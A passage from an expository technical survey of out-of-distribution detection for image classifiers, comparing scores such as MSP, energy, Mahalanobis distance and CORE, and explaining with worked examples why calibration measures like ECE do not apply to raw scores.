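| Score | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
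|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.5% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

Normalizing the features to length 1 raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by almost 19 points on ResNet-50, and the normalized distance beat both the MSP and energy on all five networks. The nearest-neighbour score did worse than chance on ViT. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute this to hubness, in which a few training points in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, including unfamiliar ones. The small training sample, only about 13 images per class in the ImageNet results, also contributed. With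 the full training set, the nearest-neighbour score reached 77.8% on ViT, still below the MSP.

CORE combines energy with a second score from the features. It splits the feature vector into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it. The second score is the cosine of the angle between this remainder and the average remainder of the predicted class. In the toy network, the cat weights are (1, 1), so the cat photograph with features (2, 1) splits into (1.5, 1.5) and a remainder of (0.5, −0.5). The training cats in the earlier example have remainders that point the same way, except for one cat at (2, 2) whose remainder is zero, so the photograph's second score is 1. A horse with features (1.2, 1.8) has the same cat logit, 3, but its remainder, (−0.3, 0.3), points the opposite way, so its second score is −1.

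The two scores have very different scales, since energy scores typically lie between 5 and 30 and a cosine between −1 and 1. If they were simply added, energy would dominate. Yang, Kim and Bahk subtract from each score its mean on the training data and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose energy has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, and the cosine has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

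| Input | Energy | Cosine | Plain sum | Sum after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| B | 12 | 0.6 | 12.6 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The plain sum ranks A as more familiar, although A's cosine is four standard deviations below the mean. Standardizing the two scores reverses the order and gives them a common unit, but −3 is still not a probability.

Over the five networks, energy alone averaged 80.6%, the cosine alone 81.3% and the combination 84.9%. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the two scores complement each other because they come from orthogonal parts of the features. That overstates the case, because energy uses the logits of all the classes, and these also depend on the remainder. In the toy network, the dog logit depends only on the remainder. They measured correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the two scores, which are low enough for a combination to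 help but are not zero.

Some combinations are less reliable. ComboOOD, which adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, had the highest AUROC on ResNet-18, 87.7%, but only 71.2% on ViT. Using all the training data raised the ViT result to 83.7%. CORE beat the normalized Mahalanobis distance by only 1.3 points on average, so most of the improvement over the older feature scores came from normalization.

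### Scores trained on example outliers

The energy score, the plain Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score can be computed without OOD images. ODIN's original procedure uses some OOD images to choose two settings. Other methods train the network on a large set of example outliers, such as assorted photographs from the internet. This changes what the score means, because the network learns to distinguish the known classes from those particular outliers.

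Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what three such methods would learn with unlimited data. All three depend on p(in), the probability that the input comes from the training distribution rather than from the outliers, and on the usual class probabilities given that it does. For example, an image might have p(in) = 0.6 and class probabilities of 0.9 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0 for truck.

- **An extra class.** The network has a fourth class, "none of the above", and all outliers get this label. Its ideal output is 0.54 for cat, 0.06 for dog, 0 for truck and 0.40 for none of the above. The score can be 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which is p(in), or the largest probability of a known class, 0.54.
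- **Outlier exposure.** The network keeps its three classes, and training pushes its output on outliers towards (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The ideal probability of class k is p(in) × p_k + (1 − p(in))/3, which gives 0.673, 0.193 and 0.133. The score is the MSP, 0.673.
- **Energy training.** The network learns the usual class probabilities, and an additional loss penalizes energy scores that are too low on training images or too high on outliers. If those limits are 23 and 5, the ideal energy score is 5 + 18 × p(in) = 15.8.

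After outlier exposure, the 0.673 mixes class confidence with familiarity. It differs from both the probability of "cat" among the known classes (0.9) and the probability that the image is a familiar cat (0.54). Energy training keeps class confidence and familiarity separate. Log loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, so the additional loss can use that level to store p(in). The resulting energy score has a definite meaning, at least in theory, unlike the energy score of an ordinary network.

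Even then, p(in) depends on the share of outliers in the training data. If half the training examples were outliers, a p(in) of 0.6 means that the image is 1.5 times as likely under the training distribution as under the outlier distribution. If only one in ten inputs is an outlier in deployment, p(in) for the same image should be 0.93. Changing the share of outliers changes the values of p(in) but not the ranking of the images, while changing the type of outliers can change both.

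Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with photographs from OpenImages as outliers. Their experiments show how much the choice of outliers matters. The table gives FPR95 for other OpenImages photographs, for two of the seven OOD datasets not used in training, and on average over all seven.

| Score | OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
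| MSP, no outliers | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Extra class, p(in) | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Extra class, largest known class | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| Energy training | 1.4% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |

The p(in) score from the extra class was almost perfect on the kind of outlier used in training, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than a network that had never been trained on outliers. The network had learned to separate CIFAR-10 images from OpenImages photographs, and CIFAR-100 images are much more like the former, so a high p(in) is correct for that task. Taking class confidence into account reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 72.0% to 55.2%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest probability among the known classes as the safest score when future outliers are unknown. They found no clear winner overall, whereas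 Liu and colleagues, using a different set of outliers, had reported a clear advantage for energy training over outlier exposure.

Training with outliers does not always help much on larger problems. Wan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-200, using other ImageNet classes as the outliers for ImageNet-200. On near inputs, outlier exposure reduced FPR95 from 48.2% to 19.8% for CIFAR-10, but only from 54.8% to 52.6% for ImageNet-200. On far inputs for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.2%, compared with 90.1% for MSP on an ordinary network.

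Wan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the uniform target. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, outlier exposure trains the network to assign a school bus equal probabilities of being a cat and a truck. Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with the network's own output at a higher, learned temperature, so the target for the bus can still favor truck over cat. This further reduced FPR95 on near inputs, to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.8% for ImageNet-200. Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula for outlier exposure doesn't apply to AOE, because the target for outliers varies from image to image.

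Ray's method ends with a small network that takes a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the entropy of the class probabilities, and outputs what Ray calls a calibrated probability of being in-distribution. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.897 for nearest neighbours and 0.887 for ODIN. But Ray trained the network on 5,000 images of house numbers, and other house numbers made up one of the three test sets. The other two methods had no such training, so the comparison favours Ray's method. The probability also depends on the outliers used in training. With other kinds of outliers, there is no guarantee that 90% of the inputs given a probability of 0.9 will be in-distribution.

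## Three different questions: which class, whether the prediction is right, and whether the input is familiar

Ray's network outputs the probability that an input is in-distribution, while softmax outputs the probability that it belongs to a given class. When the toy classifier labels a photograph "cat", there are three things one might want to know:

1. Which class does the photograph belong to, if it belongs to one of the known classes?
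2. Is the prediction "cat" correct?
3. Did the photograph come from the training distribution?

The three questions can have different correct answers. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish between 100 photographs. Fifty come from the training distribution, 20 come from a new camera but still show cats, dogs or trucks, and 30 show other animals. Cats make up 90% of each of the first two groups, so 63 photographs show cats. The class probability of "cat" should then be 63/70 = 0.9, because it only covers photographs of cats, dogs or trucks. The probability that the prediction "cat" is correct is 63/100 = 0.63, and the probability that the photograph came from the training distribution is 50/100 = 0.5.

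### Familiar or unfamiliar, correct or wrong

A classifier can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one. The table divides another 100 photographs into four groups, with an example of each.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear photograph of a cat, classified as "cat" (80 photographs) | A photograph of a cat next to a dog, labelled "cat" but classified as "dog" (5) |
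| Unfamiliar | A blurred photograph of a truck, classified as "truck" (9) | A horse, classified as "dog" (6) |

A perfect error detector would reject the 11 photographs in the right-hand column, leaving only correct predictions. A perfect OOD detector would reject the 15 in the bottom row. It would be an imperfect error detector, because it would reject nine correct predictions and leave five wrong ones among the remaining 85, an error rate of 5.9%.

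The difference also shows up with real detectors. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares an OOD detector with a threshold on the MSP as ways to decide which brain recordings a classifier should answer. On familiar recordings, the MSP threshold was more useful. With it, the classifier answered 88.1% of recordings and scored 83.8% on those, compared with 98.5% and 80.8% with the OOD detector. After the researchers mixed in OOD recordings, the classifier answered only 49.5% with the OOD detector and still scored 80.7%. With the MSP threshold, it still answered 89.2%, but its score fell to 69.3%.

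OOD scores also tend not to distinguish between the two cells of the bottom row. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) reports a test with five known CIFAR-10 classes. Standard scores separated batches containing new classes from clean batches with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.57 when the same scores had to separate new classes from known classes with altered colours and lighting. An engineer therefore can't tell from such a score's alarm whether the classifier needs a new class or only an adjustment for the lighting.

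### The ideal score for each task

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking a person has a loss of 0.2. If a prediction has probability p of being correct, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is above 0.8. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. The ideal score for catching errors is the true probability of the predicted class given the full input. The same score is ideal if the system must answer a fixed share of inputs. If it answers an input with p = 0.7 and rejects one with p = 0.8, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors.

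Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove a more general version, in which the best order for accepting inputs is from lowest to highest expected loss, so the order depends on which loss is used. Suppose a model outputs (0.50, 0.50, 0) for one input and (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) for another, and both are the correct probabilities. The second prediction is less likely to be wrong, 48% against 50%, but its expected log loss is higher, 1.03 against 0.69. A system evaluated only on its number of errors should therefore accept the second input first, while one evaluated on log loss should start with the first input.

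For OOD detection, the ideal score is a ratio of densities:

p_ood(x) / p_in(x)

Here p_in(x) measures how common the input x is in the training distribution, and p_ood(x) measures how common it is among OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio p_ood(x)/p_in(x) catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other rule that flags the same share of in-distribution inputs. The ratio therefore gives the best possible AUROC and FPR95. It doesn't involve the class labels or the classifier's predictions.

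The next example shows how the two ideal scores can disagree. For simplicity, the detector in it can recognize only four types of photograph.

| Type of photograph | Share of familiar inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Density ratio | Probability that the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, one object | 89% | 8% | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Cat and dog together | 10% | 2% | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Blurred | 1% | 40% | 40 | 0.95 |
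| Horse | 0% | 50% | infinite | 0 |

Both scores reject horses first. Chow's rule then rejects the photographs of a cat and a dog together, while the density ratio rejects the blurred ones. If 20% of all inputs are OOD, either choice means rejecting about 18% of inputs in total:

| Types rejected | OOD inputs caught | Familiar inputs rejected | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses, cat and dog together | 52% | 10% | 2.3% |
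| Horses, blurred | 90% | 1% | 7.0% |

The second choice is much better at detecting OOD inputs but leaves an error rate three times as high. Some systems need to catch both errors and OOD inputs, and they can use rules that combine the two scores.

### Uncertainty due to limited knowledge

Many researchers use OOD detection to test measures of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge and not from randomness in the labels. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that common measures of it estimate another quantity, regret. Regret is the model's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. In one of their examples, the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model gives 0.55. The model's regret is 0.29 under log loss, but zero if the loss counts only wrong labels,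 because the model and the best possible classifier both predict "cat".

The ideal scores can be compared in a problem with one input variable where every quantity is known. One region has noisy outcomes, another has almost no training data, and in a third the correct answer changes so quickly that the model often misses it. Each score is used to reject the 20% of inputs it ranks worst. The ideal score for expected loss rejects the noisy region, the density ratio rejects the region with little training data, and regret rejects the inputs where the model's prediction is far from the best one.

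They then ranked fourteen practical methods by their performance on each task. For CIFAR-10, they estimated the true class probabilities from a set of test images with about fifty human labels each. The table shows how well the rankings agreed under log loss. Selective prediction means rejecting the inputs with the highest expected loss.

| Rankings compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 |
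| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Regret and near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Regret and far-OOD detection | 0.04 |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD detection | 0.92 |

The rankings were stable between training runs, so the low correlations aren't just noise. Regret and selective prediction ranked the methods almost identically, so OOD detection must also have ranked them very differently from selective prediction. With other losses, the correlations between regret and OOD detection were somewhat higher, from 0.22 to 0.53, and on a dataset of faces they were 0.64 and 0.47. A method's rank in OOD detection is therefore weak evidence of how well it will catch errors, and on some data almost no evidence.

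### The case against OOD scores from classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on the known classes is the wrong tool for deciding whether an input is OOD. A shorter version appeared at the ICML conference as the position paper *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. The argument goes as follows:

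1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart. The classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.
3. An input from a new class can therefore have the same features as a familiar input. The logits depend only on the features, so no score based on features or logits can separate two such inputs.
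4. Where the features do differ, they differ only in some directions, and those directions depend on the OOD inputs. A distance such as Mahalanobis has to weigh all directions without this information.
5. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known class is right. This can be high for a familiar input and low for an OOD input.
6. So these scores make errors that no adjustment to their formulas can remove.

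The first premise is a definition. The second is true of the loss function, although networks often learn more than the loss requires. The next three describe things that can happen, so the strength of the argument depends on how often they happen.

For the third premise, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified them with 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. This is an extreme case, because a network that only has to distinguish cats from vehicles can ignore most of the features that distinguish cats from other animals.

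They tested larger networks with what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of OOD photographs. They reason that if even the oracle fails on new examples, the features don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. The largest network they tested, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an "irreducible" error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

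But a linear oracle can miss information that other scores would use. Suppose a network has one feature, with cats at −1, trucks at +1 and horses at 0. No linear rule separates the horses from the rest, so the oracle's AUROC would be 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error can therefore overestimate the overlap between features.

The evidence for the fourth premise is stronger. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points, on average over four networks, by using the OOD images themselves to choose which principal components of the features to keep. For one vision transformer, however, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals.

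The test of the fifth premise used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. These inputs are familiar by definition, but they have more than one right answer, so the classifier is often uncertain. Logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. OOD inputs with low uncertainty were also common. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was above 60% for each of four logit scores, including the MSP and energy.

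They also argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. As the training set grows, a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its parameters disappears, and its epistemic uncertainty disappears with it, but OOD inputs remain as common as before. They show this for a model that is Bayesian only in its last layer. The argument is less convincing for more flexible models, because even unlimited data from one distribution may not determine their predictions on inputs outside it.

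### When a worse density model detects better

Estimating the density of the training data directly doesn't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density model is also a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with a freely chosen mean μ. The method labels an input OOD if its density under the model is low.

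The true value, μ = 0, describes familiar inputs best, but it flags an input of −3 before an input of 2. This order is wrong because an input of 2 is 7.4 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the familiar one, while an input of −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. The density ratio is exp(2x − 2), so the ideal detector flags the largest values of x. Moving μ far to the left gives nearly the same ranking, even though the model then describes the data very badly. The last column of the table covers the case where the OOD inputs have a mean of −2 instead.

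| Mean of the model, μ | Extra log loss on familiar inputs | AUROC, OOD mean 2 | AUROC, OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true value) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The worse models do better only because their errors happen to be in a direction that helps with these OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs lie on the other side, the most distorted model ranks almost everything backwards, while the accurate one does as well as before. If they are equally likely to lie on either side, the density ratio rises with distance from 0 in both directions, so the accurate model gives the best possible ranking. The example therefore proves that a density alone can't be ideal for every kind of OOD input, but it doesn't show that an accurate density is a bad choice when you have no idea what the OOD inputs will be.

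Zhang and Wischik conclude in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that a likelihood ratio is the principled score, not just a fix for density models. Using one requires an assumption about p_ood. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that scoring by density alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are uniform noise.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real features. They started from the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance, fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The model described the ImageNet features less and less well, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

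### Why imperfect scores still help

A score can be useful without equaling the density ratio if it ranks most inputs in roughly the same order, and many scores do. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to measure how much several plausible versions of the same model disagreed about an input. Using this measure to detect images from three other datasets gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.87, but they cite Li and colleagues as a reason not to expect the same from every kind of shift.

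Scores from a classifier may also work for a systematic reason. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which an OOD image shares local details with one known class, such as fur texture, but lacks the global features that relate that class to the others. The image's highest logit can then look normal while its other logits are unusual. This could answer the fifth premise, but only for OOD images that fit the model's assumptions.

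Broad pretraining helps too, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, with the largest logit as the score, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD photographs at the usual threshold, compared with 45% for the large DINOv2 model. EVA02-L did better still in more recent tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, with a best FPR95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, 16.9% on NINCO, another carefully cleaned dataset, and 1.2% on photographs of plants. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of 21 scores, chosen using the test results. EVA02-L was also pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k, the collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, so many of the "new" classes in ImageNet-OOD were not new to the network. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' own test of 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs, the best FPR95 was still 65%.

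Their experiments with models that match images to text help to locate the remaining problem. One method compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image if the other names fit better. For SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest of these models, the results on the 655 photographs were:

| Information used by the score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Known class names only | 71.8% |
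| Plus similar classes suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| Plus the true names of the OOD classes | 6.0% |

With the right names, the same features were enough to reject 94% of the OOD images, so overlapping features, the problem in the third premise, can explain only a small part of this model's errors. Most come from the fourth premise, because nobody knows in advance which differences will matter. But the middle row shows that a reasonable guess about the OOD classes removes a good part of these errors.

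Other published responses mostly accept the argument. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls its own findings complementary to it. It found that the supposed OOD class in a test with scanned documents was also in the training data, and correcting this raised one detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. In 19 clean settings, however, a linear classifier given OOD labels separated in-distribution from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) goes further. It cites Li and colleagues in rejecting OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, and uses selective prediction instead.

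Many users don't need to know whether an input is familiar. They want to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong. An AUROC of 0.6 is a failure if the aim is to separate the photographs with several objects from new classes, but someone who wants a person to check doubtful predictions may be happy to have both groups flagged. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same overlap between new inputs and low-confidence errors on familiar ones. This overlap is a serious problem for a biologist searching for new species, who would have to sort through many poor photographs of known ones, but it matters much less to a hospital that sends every doubtful scan to a doctor.

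Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, logit scores also accepted about 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, so they separated the two no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, with sentences taken from image captions. The inputs are unfamiliar, yet the model may well be right about most of them. If so, a good error detector should accept them.

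Li and colleagues are right that a classifier's scores measure something other than whether an input is OOD, and their evidence shows that this matters in practice. The scores may still be useful, but one that does well on one kind of OOD input may do poorly on another, so users have to test a score on the kinds of input that are likely to occur.

### When none of the classes is right

For a photograph of a horse, the ideal confidence for catching errors is 0, but the toy classifier's confidence can't go below 1/3.

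Calibration on the training distribution does not restrict a classifier's outputs for horses. Two classifiers could give identical, perfectly calibrated outputs for every cat, dog and truck, while one gives horses a confidence of 0.99 and the other 0.34. People often expect calibration to help with such inputs anyway. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, says that a model with useful calibrated confidence can output "I do not know" instead of an incorrect answer.

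An image has no correct class probabilities if all similar images show unknown classes. The probability of "cat" is the share of cats among similar images that show a known class. If the similar images all show horses, and "horse" isn't a known class, that share is 0/0, which is undefined.

It is common to ask a classifier for uniform class probabilities when no class is right, and outlier exposure trains networks to produce them. A reasonable argument for this uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared class probabilities if the truth is 0 for every class. With three classes, the score is 1 for an output of (1, 0, 0) and 1/3 for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Lower is better, and because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, a uniform output gets the lowest score possible.

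When an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes, a confidence spread evenly across those classes is wrong as a probability of being correct. If a three-class classifier with no horse class gives each of 100 horses a confidence of 1/3, about 33 of its predictions should be right, but none are. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5 with two classes but only 0.001 with a thousand, so spreading confidence evenly does less harm when there are many classes.

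Training for uniform outputs can also reduce accuracy on inputs that do have a right answer. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. A network trained to give uniform outputs on unfamiliar images may, for example, mislabel a blurred truck.

A uniform output is also ambiguous, because it is correct for some familiar images. If a photograph is so dark that it could equally well show a cat, a dog or a truck, each class should have probability 1/3. A guess would be right a third of the time, and a brighter photograph would probably show which class is correct. A horse belongs to none of these classes, so every guess is wrong and a better photograph doesn't help. Three class probabilities that must add up to 1 can't represent this difference, but a predictive distribution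 with an explicit OOD probability can: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) for the dark photograph and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the horse.

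## Why calibration measures do not apply to a raw score

An energy score can be low for a horse when the classifier has no horse class, whereas softmax probabilities must still sum to 1. But an energy score doesn't correspond to how often predictions are correct. If 100 predictions each have a calibrated confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. An energy score of 12.24 on each implies no such number, so counting the correct predictions can't show that 12.24 was too high or too low.

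The argument has four steps:

1. A calibration measure compares a stated probability with the observed frequency of an event.
2. A raw score is not a stated probability. All it means is that inputs with higher scores are more likely to be familiar, or to have a correct prediction.
3. Any strictly increasing function of the score means the same thing, because it puts the inputs in the same order. But the new numbers can have a completely different ECE.
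4. The ECE of a raw score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets eight right. The table shows six ways of scoring them, with expected calibration error (ECE) computed in 15 equal-width bins.

| Score of the eight right predictions | Score of the two wrong ones | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.782 |
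| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.450 |
| 0.802 | 0.801 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.801 | 0.802 | 0 | 0.001 |

The constant 0.8 has a perfect ECE of 0 but can't be used to find the errors. The scores 0.02 and 0.01 separate both errors from the correct predictions, even though their ECE is 0.782. The next three rows show the same score on other scales. For example, multiplying by 100 and subtracting 1 turns 0.02 and 0.01 into 1 and 0, which lowers the ECE to 0.

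Compressing any score into a narrow range around the classifier's accuracy gives a low ECE, because all the predictions land in one bin whose average score is close to that accuracy. This is why the scores near 0.8 have a low ECE, even in the last row, where both wrong predictions score higher than all the right ones.

Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make the expected calibration error (ECE) meaningful, because each rescaled value depends on the other images in the set. Suppose eight of ten predictions are right, each with an energy score of 12, and the two wrong ones each score 7. Subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range gives 1 for the right predictions and 0 for the wrong ones, so the ECE is 0. If an eleventh image has an energy score of 32, the same rule turns 12 into 0.2, and the ECE of the original ten predictions rises to 0.64, although their energy scores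 haven't changed.

Some scores do imply a frequency. For example, if the features of each class are Gaussian, a Mahalanobis distance implies that a certain share of familiar inputs, say 1%, lie farther from the class mean. We can check this on new familiar inputs, but ECE uses a different frequency, the share of predictions that are correct.

### How independent are ranking and calibration?

Calibration is also separate from ordering when the scores are real probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction that preserves the order of the confidences also preserves the set of inputs above any given percentile, so a system that answers the top 80% of inputs answers the same ones before and after. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three networks but left their ordering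 of inputs about as far from perfect as before. Averaging five networks improved the ordering the most, because it can reorder inputs.

*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) gives the usual reason for considering ranking before calibration, which is that recalibration can fix poor calibration later, but no change of scale can fix a poor ranking.

Exact calibration limits this independence. If a confidence is exactly calibrated at every value, predictions with higher confidence are right more often, so its AUROC can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 but no lower. The score in the table with an AUROC of 0 has a low ECE only because 0.801 and 0.802 share a bin. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE would be about 0.32.

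### Log loss and the Brier score

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one, so that a constant, uninformative predictor can't look strong. This is sensible for probabilities but does not extend to raw scores, because the Brier score and log loss both need information that a single raw score lacks.

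Log loss needs the probability of the true class, even when the classifier predicted a different one. The Brier score needs the whole list of class probabilities. If y is the true class, expanding the squares gives

Brier = 1 − 2p_y + Σ p_k²

Even the MSP is not enough on its own to compute log loss or the Brier score. For the toy output (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), the MSP is 0.844 and the prediction is wrong whether the photograph shows a dog or a truck. But log loss is 2.17 for a dog and 3.17 for a truck, and the Brier score is 1.50 for a dog and 1.64 for a truck.

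One way around this is to score only whether the prediction is right. The maximum softmax probability works as a forecast of that, but a trust score does not. For a score s, the squared error is (s − 1)² if the prediction is right and s² if it is wrong. A right prediction with a trust score of 100 would therefore have a loss of 9,801, while a wrong one with a trust score of 2 would have a loss of 4. Log loss for a wrong prediction is −log(1 − s), which is undefined when s is above 1.

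If the scores are forced into the range from 0 to 1, their squared error still depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For the ten predictions, a constant score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.16. Scores of 0.02 for the correct predictions and 0.01 for the two errors separate the two groups perfectly, but their squared error is 0.77. Rescaling those same scores to 1 and 0 reduces the squared error to 0.

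### Temperature can reorder the inputs

With two classes, temperature scaling always changes the scale of the MSP without changing the ranking. The MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same temperature keeps the gaps in order. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) uses temperature scaling to show that ECE can vary while two ranking measures stay fixed.

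With three or more classes, only the order of the classes within each input is safe, a distinction that *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) already makes. These two images help to show why the order of the inputs can change:

| Temperature | MSP for logits (5, 4, −10) | MSP for logits (5, 3.2, 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

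In the image with logits (5, 4, −10), one class is 1 below the predicted class and the other is 15 below, so its probability is negligible. In the other image, both remaining classes are 1.8 below the predicted class. At a temperature of 1, the predicted class has a lower probability in the first image, since exp(−1) = 0.37 is greater than 2 × exp(−1.8) = 0.33. At higher temperatures, the size of the gaps matters less and the number of nearby classes matters more. The order of the two images reverses at a temperature of 0.8 / ln 2, or about 1.15, which is well within the range that people fit for calibration.

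*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four classes and three images:

| Temperature | Image A | Image B | Image C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |

With more than two classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a different score at each temperature. According to Rabanser and Papernot, earlier studies measured real but limited gains in ranking.

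The scale argument still holds, because it only requires that at least one increasing function changes the ECE. Squaring the MSP, for example, keeps the inputs in the same order for any number of classes but lowers every confidence below 1.

### Is the MSP only a score too?

Someone might object that this distinction between probabilities and scores is arbitrary. The MSP is often miscalibrated, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used it only to rank inputs. They might also ask why ECE should make sense for the MSP but not for a rescaled energy score, when both lie between 0 and 1.

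People offer the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as an estimate of how likely the predicted class is to be correct, and counting the correct predictions can show that this estimate was too high or too low. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a classifier's confidence in this way, as an estimate of the probability that the predicted class is the true one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models between confidence, which requires a ground truth, and uncertainty, the spread of the model's predictive state, which has none.

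Training also gives some reason to expect the MSP to be somewhere near the share of predictions that are right, because networks learn by minimizing log loss, a proper scoring rule. Ordinary training does not push a rescaled energy score towards that share.

The objection is correct that a score's formula alone doesn't determine whether calibration measures apply to it. ODIN's score at a temperature of 1,000 is still a softmax output, but nobody presents 0.1009 as the probability that a prediction is right, so its ECE would be as meaningless as an energy score's. ConfidNet is a harder case because its output does estimate a probability, but not the probability of being right. Its ECE would therefore be above zero even if it estimated its target perfectly.

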